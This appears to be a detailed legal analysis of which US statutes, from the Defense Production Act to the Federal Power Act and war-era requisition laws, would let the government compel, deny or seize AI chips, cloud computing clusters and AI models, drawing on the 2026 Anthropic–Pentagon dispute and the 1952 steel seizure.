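Section 101(b) requires two further findings before Commerce can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and there must be no other way to meet defense needs without disrupting normal civilian distribution so much that it causes appreciable hardship. Under the regulation, the commerce secretary makes these findings in writing and the president approves them. The wording of section 101(b) requires them only for controlling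 civilian distribution, so the Defense Department would not need them for its rated order. Dodge, however, treats them as a condition for any use of Title I.

It is unclear whether the government would need to make the section 101(b) findings before allocating cloud computing, because the section refers only to a "material" and not to a service or a facility. AI chips are clearly materials, so an order controlling who could buy them would require the findings. If Commerce instead allocated computing time, it could argue that this was a service and that the findings were unnecessary. A cloud company could reply that the Act's definition of materials includes services "ancillary to the use of" them and that renting out a chip is such a service, so a cautious president would make the findings anyway.

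Trump made both findings for another product, scrap containing critical minerals, in the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), dated 30 July. A week later, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a directive covering tungsten scrap and "black mass", the material that recyclers get by shredding lithium-ion batteries. From 27 August, sellers in the United States had to sell all of it to buyers in the country unless the bureau granted an exception, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The directive lasts a year, and the bureau took public comments only after publishing it.

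Commerce went from presidential finding to binding order in four weeks. It could probably act as quickly to keep AI chips in the country. Reserving computing power would be harder, because officials would have to decide how much each company had to provide and what counted as equivalent capacity across different chips, networks and software. The scrap order also leaves sellers free to choose among American buyers, so it is not a precedent for taking a service from one customer and giving it to another.

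### The Act expires on 11 December 2026

Most of the Act's provisions are temporary, and Congress has recently renewed those provisions for only months at a time. They expired on 30 September 2025. That November, Congress revived them until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December 2025, the annual defense bill extended them to 30 September 2026.

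A stopgap funding law set the Act's current expiry date of 11 December 2026. Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a text dated 2 August, replaces 30 September 2026 with that date in the Act's expiry clause. The Senate passed the measure 90 to 6 on 8 August and the House passed it 370 to 48 on 1 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), and it became law the next day.

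Government funding runs out on the same day, and Congress has been working on another extension. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that on 3 December Senate leaders were planning to combine a stopgap funding measure with the annual defense bill. On 8 December the House Appropriations Committee announced a funding bill with the word "Extensions" in its title (*Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). Either bill could also extend the Defense Production Act again, but with three days left, the House committee had only just published its bill.

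If the Act lapses, the president loses the Title I powers used in the example. Section 707 has no expiry date, so the cloud company would keep its defense for having obeyed an earlier order. Under section 706, the government could still prosecute violations from before the lapse. The Defense Department might still be able to rate some military orders, because the regulation cites other laws as authority, including the draft law.

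### Would H.R. 7688 narrow these powers?

A longer-term renewal pending in the House, H.R. 7688, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would extend the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. As of mid-August, no senator had introduced a matching bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In June, supporters also filed its Title I language as a proposed amendment to the annual defense bill.

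The bill would add a condition to section 101(b) of Title I, which restricts only control over the civilian distribution of a material. The president could use that control only to address a national emergency that the president has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Defense Department could still send a rated order for the example cluster without any emergency. If computing time is a service and not a material, the condition might not apply to an allocation order for it either. The Congressional Research Service treats the condition as a limit on all of Title I, but its placement in section 101(b) does not support that reading.

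Some of the bill's other changes would have a larger effect. It would limit control of civilian distribution to one year, plus a single extension of up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that it was essential. It would raise the maximum fine to $100,000 and send all civil challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. It would also remove the words "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so the president would have to consider an order necessary. This would make only a marginal difference, since the president would still make that judgment.

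One provision of the bill would let agencies waive "relevant regulations" to speed up the procurement of critical technologies under Title I. The bill's definition of these technologies, taken from the law on foreign investment, covers many goods under US export controls and so probably includes advanced AI chips. An agency might use such a waiver to shorten the time a cloud company has to answer a rated order, or to skip the plan that Commerce must write before an allocation.

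Presidents would have little trouble meeting the emergency condition where it applied. Dozens of national emergencies are already in force, and presidents have renewed the oldest, over Iran, every year since 1979. But the bill requires that the powers "address" the emergency, so the president could not cite just any emergency. The energy emergency that Trump declared in January 2025 would be a weak basis for allocating AI chips, although Clean Power Press (2025) reports that a later order relied on it to use other parts of the Act for minerals. The emergency that President Joe Biden declared in August 2023 over rival countries' progress in military technologies would fit better, because it specifically concerned semiconductors and AI.

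The president could also declare a new emergency the same day. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define "emergency", and Congress can end one over the president's objection only by overriding a veto. The condition would still require the president to name an emergency publicly and defend its connection to the order in court. The one-year limit would probably constrain a determined president more, because it is unclear whether a new declaration would restart the year.

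## What happened when US officials turned the Act on AI companies?

President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make AI companies report on their largest models and clusters. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, and in November the Washington Post reported that he and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using it to pressure Nvidia. Neither 2026 episode led to a publicly known Title I order, so the courts have not had to decide how far Title I applies to AI.

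### The 2023 reporting rule

Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, relied on Title VII of the Act, which lets the president demand reports and records from companies. Any company training a large enough model had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its security measures and who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also had to report the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. Any company that acquired, built or held a large enough computing cluster had to report the cluster's location and total computing power.

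The order set temporary reporting thresholds, which Commerce could change. They covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if it learned mainly from biological sequence data. They also covered any cluster in a single data center that had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second. The example cluster of 250,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 5 × 10²⁰ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, five times the threshold. At 40% of that speed, it could train a reportable model in about six days.

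Critics argued that Biden had exceeded the statute. Title VII lets the president collect information needed to administer the Act, including for studies of whether US industry can support national defense, but the critics said Congress had not meant it to be used for a standing system to supervise commercial products. The administration answered that the government could not judge whether the AI industry could support defense without knowing what companies were building and whether it was reliable. This argument is stronger for reports on computing clusters than for reports on safety tests, because such a study would normally measure the size and location of industrial capacity.

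President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Commerce had proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports but had not finished it, and no court had ruled on the objection. The government therefore lost a way to keep an up-to-date list of large US clusters, which officials would want when planning a requisition.

The order still matters as a precedent because, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, a company will now find it harder to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But the power to ask questions under Title VII is much milder than the power to compel supply under Title I, and Rozenshtein calls the move from one to the other "an enormous escalation".

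### Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers, but they still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI surveillance could do.

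Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. This account of the meeting, which the government did not dispute, comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

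Anthropic had already supplied Claude to the department or its contractors, and could no longer change the model, shut it down or see how the military used it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically. Hegseth therefore wanted permission for the restricted uses rather than a larger or faster supply.

### Priority access, new terms and retraining

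Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published his analysis the day after the meeting. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, but in the article he gives the government's arguments considerable weight. He argues that whether the Act would support an order depends on what the government demands.

The government has a strong legal position if it only wants priority access to an existing product. It would get the same model as other customers, on the same terms, but would be served first when capacity was short. Rozenshtein considers this power well established, because agencies regularly use it to buy software and IT services. The power would not have helped Hegseth, because the same terms would have included the two restrictions.

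An order to supply Claude without those restrictions is harder to classify. The government could argue that the product was unchanged because the model would have the same weights and abilities. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service and that it did not sell Claude without them to anyone. On either view, Anthropic would have one of the usual grounds for refusing a rated order, but Commerce can direct the company to accept the order anyway.

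The government could also use the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of this wording arguably favors the government. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk".

Commerce's own policy weakens that argument because it reserves allocation for shortages that rated orders cannot solve. Hegseth had told Anthropic that his department had "many other vendors to choose from", so it was objecting to one supplier's terms rather than facing a shortage of AI models. Commerce could change its policy, but a court would probably expect it to explain why.

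A demand to retrain Claude to remove restraints built into the model would be the hardest to defend. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. But a retrained model looks much more like a new product, and it is unclear whether the Act can make a company supply something it does not already make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, notes that some agencies believe it can, but argues that Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly. The Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine supports his argument, because it makes judges skeptical when an agency claims vast powers from ambiguous wording.

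Rozenshtein's closest analogy is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in court procedure, so the government would start from a stronger position under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic could also argue that training a model involves editorial choices, and that the First Amendment prevents the government from making it build a model that expresses values the company rejects. The courts have not settled this question.

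If the department had issued an order, Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest, since defying an order can be a crime, and immediately ask a court to block it. Rozenshtein adds that Hegseth did not need to win such a case, because a credible threat might be enough to change the company's behavior, though it did not do so in this instance.

### Why the dispute became a case about supply chains

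At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain-risk designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out. Officials were still demanding supply during that period, but neither man's announcement cited the Defense Production Act.

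Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March under two procurement laws. Challenges under one of them, a 2018 statute, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC (the D.C. Circuit), so Anthropic sued there as well as in California.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law before her, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She held that the law was aimed at covert acts, not at openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it due process. The threat to use the Defense Production Act counted against the government because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling the company a danger.

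Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. This argument is somewhat convincing for future versions of a model, which the vendor trains, but much less so for the copies the department already had.

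The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the 2018 law to cover the risk that any person might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. It held that the law applied to Anthropic because the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law but disagreed with her about why the government had acted, finding that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on AI policy. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

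Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands and the one under section 3252 does not.

Neither court ruled on Title I, but the D.C. Circuit's decisions matter for anyone resisting an order under it. In April the court had refused to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A cloud company that received a rated order in wartime might also be refused quick relief, especially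 if H.R. 7688 passes and sends such cases to this court.

If the September ruling stands, it also gives officials another way to put pressure on a cloud company. An operator can close a customer's account, so the department could argue for excluding the operator on the grounds that it might deny service. Anthropic told the California court that it stood to lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. But excluding a cloud company gives the government no computing power, and would also hurt the department if it depended on the company's machines.

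### Could the Act have put pressure on Nvidia?

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, resigned on 12 November 2026 after admitting to an extramarital affair. The board reinstated him on 23 November. The Washington Post then reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and others had discussed threatening to use the Defense Production Act to get Huang back. A Defense Department official said the conversations "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). Trump said he had persuaded the board himself. It is unclear whether anyone at Nvidia heard of a possible order.

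The Act does not let a president choose a private company's executives, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*, so the threat would have had to work indirectly. An unnamed administration official told the Washington Post that the government could "force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects", which would reduce its profits.

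Title I does allow something like this. Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them, so in practice the government would mostly control who received the finished chips. The Defense Department could place rated orders, which Nvidia would have to fill before orders from Amazon or Microsoft. Unlike an order to a cloud company, an order to Nvidia would give the department new chips without displacing a cloud customer, though the department would still need buildings and electricity for them.

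Whether such orders would hurt Nvidia much is less clear. If the department ordered standard chips, the delays would annoy other customers, but Nvidia would still make its usual profit. If the department wanted a special, less profitable military product, Nvidia could object that it did not supply one, though Commerce could override the objection. The department would also have to pay for the chips. At about $100,000 per chip, the price TechSpot reported for the Abilene site, 10,000 chips would cost $1 billion.

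An allocation order could divert many more chips, but Commerce's policy on shortages would again be an obstacle. A court might also ask whether national defense was the real reason for the order. Lin treated the department's rushed paperwork and changing explanations as signs that its stated reason for designating Anthropic was a pretext. A court would have similar reason to suspect orders that arrived while officials were pressing the board to rehire its chief executive.

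### Is computing power easier to demand than a changed model?

The government can demand computing power more easily than a changed model if the company already rents out its machines on terms the government will accept. Renting out AI chips is a cloud company's ordinary business, so the company could not claim that it doesn't offer the service, whereas retraining a model means making something new. Rozenshtein's distinctions can be extended to the example cluster.

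| Type of demand | To the cloud company | To the AI developer | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing product, ahead of other customers | 100,000 chips on standard terms | Ordinary access to its model | Few, if it can meet the date |
| Existing product on new terms | The same chips for a use its contract forbids | The model without usage limits | The buyer refuses its regular terms |
| New product | A different kind of cluster that it does not offer | A retrained model | It does not supply this |

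Another reason is that Title I cannot make individual engineers or researchers work. Running a cluster mostly involves maintenance that the company's staff already do for other customers. Retraining a model depends more on the judgment of a few researchers, who could resign or do the work badly.

It is also easier to check whether a company has obeyed an order for computing power than an order to retrain a model. The department can count the working chips and measure their speed, but it would struggle to establish whether a reluctant developer had retrained a model as well as it could. The department's lawyers argued in California that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude. If that fear was reasonable, it was a good reason not to force Anthropic to produce one.

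The First Amendment argument is weaker for computing power too. Renting out machines involves few choices that resemble an editor's, even if a cloud company dislikes what the government runs on them. A developer's decisions about what its model should refuse to do are closer to expression, although courts may still decide that the Constitution does not protect them.

A demand for a copy of an existing model falls between a demand for computing power and a demand for a changed model. Anthropic already provided Claude for use on military systems, so another copy of the same version might count as an existing product. A developer that offered only online access could argue it had never sold its weights. An order to the cloud company would not solve this problem, because the weights stored on its machines belong to the developer.

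The government might be able to avoid the problem by taking only the chips and running a willing developer's model on them. By February, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work. The Pentagon could then use the cloud company's 100,000 chips for purposes the displaced developer opposed, without ordering that developer to do anything.

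## Which US laws allow the government to take possession of a data center?

A rated order leaves the cloud company in charge of its machines. The government would need a different law to run the building itself or lock everyone else out. Title II of the Defense Production Act would have worked well, but it lapsed in 1953 and Congress has not replaced it. The remaining laws deal with factories, telephone lines, foreign property, land and electricity, and none clearly covers a commercial cluster.

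### The requisition power that lapsed in 1953

The *Defense Production Act of 1950*, as originally enacted, let the president requisition equipment, supplies and component parts, along with any materials or facilities needed to make, service or operate them. He could take the property outright or take only its use. He first had to determine that the property was needed for national defense, that the need was too urgent to wait or to look for another source, and that the government had exhausted every other way of getting it on fair terms.

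The president set the compensation. An owner who thought it too low received 75% of that amount promptly and had three years to sue for more. Once the government no longer needed land or a building, it had to return the property if the original owner wanted it and paid its fair value.

AI chips are equipment, and the building that houses them is a facility needed to operate them. Under Title II, the president could therefore have taken the use of all 100,000 chips in the example cluster for six months, along with the landlord's building. The last of the three findings would have been the hardest to make, because the government still had another way of getting the computing power if the cloud company was willing to fill a rated order.

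Title II was also broader than the wartime law it was modeled on. The U.S. Congress' *To authorize the President of the United States to requisition property* (1941) exempted machinery that was in actual use and necessary to an operating business, but Title II did not. Under the 1941 exemption, the government could have taken spare chips from a warehouse but not chips that a cloud company was renting out.

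In 1951 Congress amended Title II of the Defense Production Act to add a power to condemn land. President Harry Truman did not use it when he seized the steel mills in April 1952, and the government told the Supreme Court that the procedure was "much too cumbersome". According to Else (2009), *Defense Production Act*, Congress ended Title II on 30 June 1953, in the wake of the steel strike. Congress repealed the lapsed text in September 2009.

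### Seizing a plant whose owner refuses an order

Several older laws let the president place compulsory orders and take over the plant of an owner who refuses. The government last relied on them when the Defense Production Act lapsed between October 1990 and August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. As Else describes, President George H. W. Bush cited these laws in Executive Order 12742 to preserve the priority of military orders.

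That order gave cabinet secretaries the power to place orders but not to take property. It made the Commerce Department responsible for goods such as AI chips. If the Defense Production Act expires on 11 December, officials could use these laws to order goods for the military, but the president would have to decide on any seizure.

Under 10 U.S.C. § 4882, *Industrial mobilization* (renumbered from § 2538 in 2021), the president may order necessary products from any person or manufacturing industry "in time of war or when war is imminent". If a plant's owner refuses to put the order first, to make what the government ordered or to charge a reasonable price, the president may take immediate possession of the plant. The government must pay the owner a "fair and just rental", and anyone who disobeys faces up to three years in prison.

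Section 4882 covers a plant that is equipped to manufacture arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or that a department head believes could readily be converted to do so. A factory that makes chips or assembles servers fits this description, but a data center does not manufacture anything in the ordinary sense. The government could argue that a trained model is a military supply, and that a court should defer to the department head's opinion. But that opinion is about whether a plant can be converted, not whether training a model is manufacturing.

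The law does not define war or imminence. Congress last declared war in 1942, so the president would probably have to argue that undeclared hostilities count as war. That argument could fail. In *United States v. Averette* (1970), during the Vietnam War, the highest US military court held that the phrase "in time of war" in the military justice code meant a war declared by Congress. The president could more easily claim that war was imminent.

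Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act (50 U.S.C. § 3816), the draft law, can be used without a war. It applies when the president determines that prompt delivery of certain goods is "in the interest of the national security". If a company fails to fill a government order for those goods on time or give it the required priority, the president may take possession of "any plant, mine, or other facility", which clearly includes a data center, and operate it to produce what the government needs.

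Section 3816 covers only "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program, and computing time is more naturally a service. Congress later added services to Title I of the Defense Production Act, which originally covered only materials and facilities, but it never added them to section 3816. A federal appeals court also held in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015) that "articles" in a tariff law meant physical things and not digital data. That case concerned a different statute, but a cloud company would certainly cite it.

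The government might do better to order the chips themselves. Under the law, a facility counts as capable of producing an article if it is already "producing or furnishing" it, and a company that rents out chips arguably furnishes them. The company could respond that it furnishes only access, because the chips never leave its building.

Section 3816 is also slow for large orders. Before placing an order worth more than $25 million, which buys about 250 chips at roughly $100,000 each, the president must notify the armed services committees and wait for 60 days of continuous congressional session. Either house may disapprove the order during that time. Breaks of more than three days by either house do not count toward the 60 days, and a final adjournment breaks the session, so a notice sent in December 2026 would probably have to start again with the new Congress in January. In *INS v. Chadha*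 (1983), the Supreme Court held that one house cannot block executive action by itself, so the veto is probably invalid, but the duty to notify and wait might survive.

A less familiar law from March 1917, now 50 U.S.C. § 82, allows the president "in time of war" to requisition all or part of any factory so that the government can use or run it. The president can do this even if the owner has no contract with the government and has not refused anything. Congress defined "factory" to include a building used for "manufacture, assembling, construction, or any process".

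Read literally, "any process" could include processing data. A court would probably be skeptical, because judges tend to interpret a general term at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and the items here are workshops, engine works and shipyards. The law is also mainly about ships and war material, although only one of its four powers mentions the Navy. Even so, this would be the government's best textual argument for taking over and running a data center if Congress declared war, though imminent war would not be enough.

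### Closing the network connection

Section 706 of the Communications Act, 47 U.S.C. § 606, succeeds the power that President Wilson used over radio stations in 1917. Under subsection (d), a president who has proclaimed "a state or threat of war involving the United States" may close "any facility or station for wire communication", remove its equipment, or let a government department use or control it in return for just compensation. The power lasts until six months after the war or threat ends, unless Congress ends it sooner.

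The Communications Act defines wire communication to include the facilities, apparatus and services "incidental to" sending signals by wire or cable. The fiber-optic lines that connect a data center to the internet clearly qualify. It is less clear that the AI chips do, because they are mainly used for computing. US communications regulators have distinguished between transmitting data and processing it since the 1960s, so a cloud company would have a good argument that section 706 covers only its network equipment.

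By controlling the network equipment, the government could still deny a tenant use of the cluster. If it closed the outside connection, the tenant could not log in remotely and its model could not answer users. A training run that already had its data on site might continue. To stop that, officials would have to remove the switches that connect the racks to one another, and argue that signals traveling across a room are also wire communication, since the definition sets no minimum distance.

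The separate radio power in subsection (c) would be of little use for taking a data center. The president can invoke it in any proclaimed national emergency, even without a threat of war, but it covers only radio stations and devices suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Servers emit some radio noise, but it can't be used for navigation.

### Property with a foreign interest

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 50 U.S.C. §§ 1701–1702, is the basis for most US financial sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He may then block, regulate, or "direct and compel" the use or transfer of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest".

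If the cloud company, the landlord, the developer and their lenders are all American, the Act offers no obvious way to reach the example cluster. There could be a foreign interest if a tenant, a part-owner or a bank that had lent money against the chips were foreign. The government would have a strong legal basis for blocking a Chinese company from renting the cluster. Freezing the whole cluster because a foreign bank held a small part of the debt would be a far more aggressive use of the Act, though officials could cite the word "any" to defend it.

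Blocking property stops people from dealing with it but does not make the government its owner. The government can confiscate property under the Act only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has suffered a foreign attack, and only if the property belongs to foreign persons, organizations or countries that took part in or aided the hostilities or attack. The president could try to use the Act's power to "direct and compel" to make an operator run government work on a partly foreign-owned cluster, but officials have mostly used the Act to stop transactions.

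The Act could also help the government find out who has a stake in a cluster. It lets the president require "any person" to keep records and report under oath on transactions the Act covers (Brennan Center, 2020). These reports would partly replace the ones companies had to make on large clusters under President Biden's 2023 order, but only where there was a foreign interest.

### Condemning the land and building

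The government can condemn real estate without any emergency. Under 40 U.S.C. § 3113, an official who already has authority to acquire land for a public use may acquire it through a court. Section 3114 provides a faster procedure, in which the government files a "declaration of taking," deposits its estimate of the compensation, and immediately receives title. A judge then sets the date by which the occupants must leave, and the parties can argue about the price afterward.

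The official must have that authority first, and military departments generally need Congress to authorize a land purchase. A separate law, 10 U.S.C. § 2663, lets them condemn land, including for temporary use. If there is a war or one is imminent, they can take the land as soon as they file the case. But the law covers only listed purposes, such as fortifications, training camps and munitions plants, and computing is not one of them.

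Condemnation is also poorly suited to data centers because the building and the servers can have different owners. The government could take the landlord's building, the substation and the cooling plant, and end the cloud company's lease. But the servers slide in and out of racks and belong to someone other than the landlord, so they are probably movable property that the cloud company could take away. The government would then have evicted the developer and shut down the site without obtaining any chips.

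That might be enough for some purposes. For example, a government that already had AI chips but nowhere to run them could use a building with a 200-megawatt power supply.

### Emergency orders over electricity

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, 16 U.S.C. § 824a(c), is the only one of these powers that the government has recently used on data centers. During a war or an electricity emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of generating capacity, the energy secretary may order the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy".

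Energy Secretary Chris Wright used it during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01*, issued on 24 January, let ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, direct data centers and other large customers to turn on their backup generators and batteries. The order expressly included "hyperscaler facilities", those of the largest cloud companies. ERCOT could give these directions only as a last resort, shortly before or during forced power cuts. The order exempted generators that served critical needs at places such as defense sites, hospitals and emergency call centers.

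The order was compulsory for the owners. ERCOT (2026) told its market that an amended version, issued the next day, required affected customers to run their generators when directed. On 26 January Wright issued similar orders for Duke Energy in the Carolinas and for PJM, the grid operator for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois and for Washington, DC, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright issues two emergency orders to stabilize the grid* (2026). All the orders were short. The Texas order expired after three days, and the PJM order expired on 2 February after an extension. On 4 February, after both had expired, the department granted requests to rehear them.

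These orders show that the government can control privately owned equipment at a data center within hours, without a war and without sending anyone to the site. But the orders applied to generators, so an operator that obeyed could keep its AI chips running and serve the same customers.

Later orders came closer to restricting the data centers themselves. During a heat wave in May, PJM expected to have less than 5,800 megawatts in reserve at the peak. It asked for authority to make data centers rely on their own generators instead of the grid, and the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) let PJM direct them to run those generators. *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* (Zhang, 2026) described this as permission to curtail data centers. The department issued further backup-generation orders for PJM on 30 June, 14 July and 1 September. In October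 it issued another emergency order, covering "large-load customers" (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).

A cluster can run without the grid only as long as it has generators and fuel. The example cluster uses about 200 megawatts for its computing equipment alone. A large diesel generator burns roughly 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour, so the cluster would need about 14,000 gallons of diesel an hour. If the operator had too few generators or could not get fuel deliveries, an order to leave the grid would force the operator to switch off some of the chips.

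The energy secretary could not easily use this power to shut down data centers at will. Outside a war, the emergency has to concern electricity, and the order has to be a reasonable way to meet it. If the secretary cut off electricity to a single AI developer during mild weather because its training run seemed dangerous, the developer would have a strong case that the emergency was a pretext.

### How Congress writes an explicit power

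Congress has been much clearer about ships. *46 USC Appendix 1242*, an earlier version of 46 U.S.C. § 56301, let the transportation secretary buy or requisition ships and boats belonging to US citizens, or requisition only their use. The power is available during any national emergency the president has declared by proclamation, or whenever he proclaims that national defense makes it advisable. The government can use it even if the shipowner has not refused an order. It might therefore be easier for the government to take a data center on a barge than one on land.

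Congress has also given the government specific powers over other strategic industries. *42 USC 2063* lets it "requisition, condemn, or otherwise acquire" facilities that produce special nuclear material, such as enriched uranium. A separate clause of Section 3816 lets the president require all US steel producers to set aside an equal percentage of their output for military orders and seize the plants of those that refuse.

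No equivalent law covers AI chips or data centers. This weakens any attempt to apply the older laws to them, because a cloud company can argue that Congress authorizes requisition explicitly when it intends to allow it. The government could reply that Congress wrote most of these laws decades before commercial clusters existed, so the omission proves little. That is a fair point about what Congress intended, but the laws still lack explicit authorization.

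The table shows whether each law would let the government use a data center, deny it to a tenant or shut it down.

| Statute | Trigger | Property it covers | What it would permit at a data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial mobilization, 10 U.S.C. § 4882 | War or imminent war, and an owner who refuses an order | Plants that can manufacture military supplies | Use, but only if computing counts as manufacturing |
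| Military Selective Service Act, section 18, 50 U.S.C. § 3816 | A national security need, and a company that fails to fill an order | Any "plant, mine, or other facility" able to supply the goods | Use, if the order is for an "article" or "material"; denial as a side effect |
| War procurement law of 1917, 50 U.S.C. § 82 | War | Factories, including buildings used for "any process" | Use and denial, if a data center counts as a factory |
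| Communications Act, section 706, 47 U.S.C. § 606(d) | A proclaimed war or threat of war | Wire communication facilities and their equipment | Denial; shutdown only if it covers the internal network; use of the network but probably not the chips |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 50 U.S.C. §§ 1701–1702 | A declared emergency over a mainly foreign threat | Property in which a foreigner has an interest | Denial, and shutdown if the government blocks all use; confiscation only from foreign attackers and those who aid them |
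| Condemnation, 40 U.S.C. §§ 3113–3114 | A public use for which an official may acquire land | Land, buildings and fixed equipment | Denial and shutdown at that site; use of the building without the chips |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c), 16 U.S.C. § 824a(c) | War or an electricity emergency | Generation and delivery of electricity | Use of backup generators; partial shutdown if the site cannot power itself |
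| Ship requisition, 46 U.S.C. § 56301 | A declared emergency or a defense proclamation | Ships and other watercraft | Nothing on land |

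## What limits a US president who takes private property?

Since none of these laws clearly covers a commercial cluster, a president might seize one without legal authority. President Harry Truman seized steel mills this way in 1952, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. Even when a law authorizes the seizure, the government has to pay the owner, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation for private property taken for public use.

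### The steel seizure of 1952

In late 1951 the steel companies and the United Steelworkers union could not agree on a new contract. President Truman referred the dispute to a federal wage board, but its proposals failed to settle it, and the union called a nationwide strike for 9 April 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to start, Truman signed Executive Order 10340, directing Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running.

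Little changed at the mills, where Sawyer told the company presidents to act as operating managers for the United States. The order let managers go on collecting and spending money in their companies' names, kept existing contracts in force and allowed dividends. The companies mainly lost control over pay and working conditions, which Sawyer could now set. A cloud company under a similar order would keep its staff and bank accounts, and it would keep its tenant unless the secretary directed otherwise.

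Truman reported the seizure to Congress on 9 April and wrote again on 21 April, but Congress did nothing. The companies sued Sawyer. On 30 April, a district judge ordered him to give up the mills, and an appeals court suspended that order the same day. The Supreme Court heard the case on 12 and 13 May and ruled six to three against the government on 2 June. The steelworkers then went on strike until late July.

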